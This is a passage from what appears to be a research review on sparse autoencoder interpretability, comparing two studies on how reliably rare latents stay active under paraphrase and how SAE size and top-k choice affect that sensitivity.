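Reconstruction improved as k grew, so choosing k by reconstruction error would give less reliable rare latents. In one setting examined in detail, the latents closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Some of these dropouts are correct, because a latent for a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase replaces that word. Extra training raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction. This training aimed to keep a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors in the paraphrase.

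The two studies disagree about what causes low sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger SAEs and higher sensitivity when more latents were active. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found almost no effect of size, and lower sensitivity for rare latents when k was larger. Either SAE size or the choice of test texts could explain the conflict. Huang, Jiang and colleagues' largest SAE had 12,288 latents, far fewer than the SAEs for Gemma. They also tested with paraphrases, which keep the meaning of the original text, while Tian and colleagues used new texts that share only a theme with the originals.
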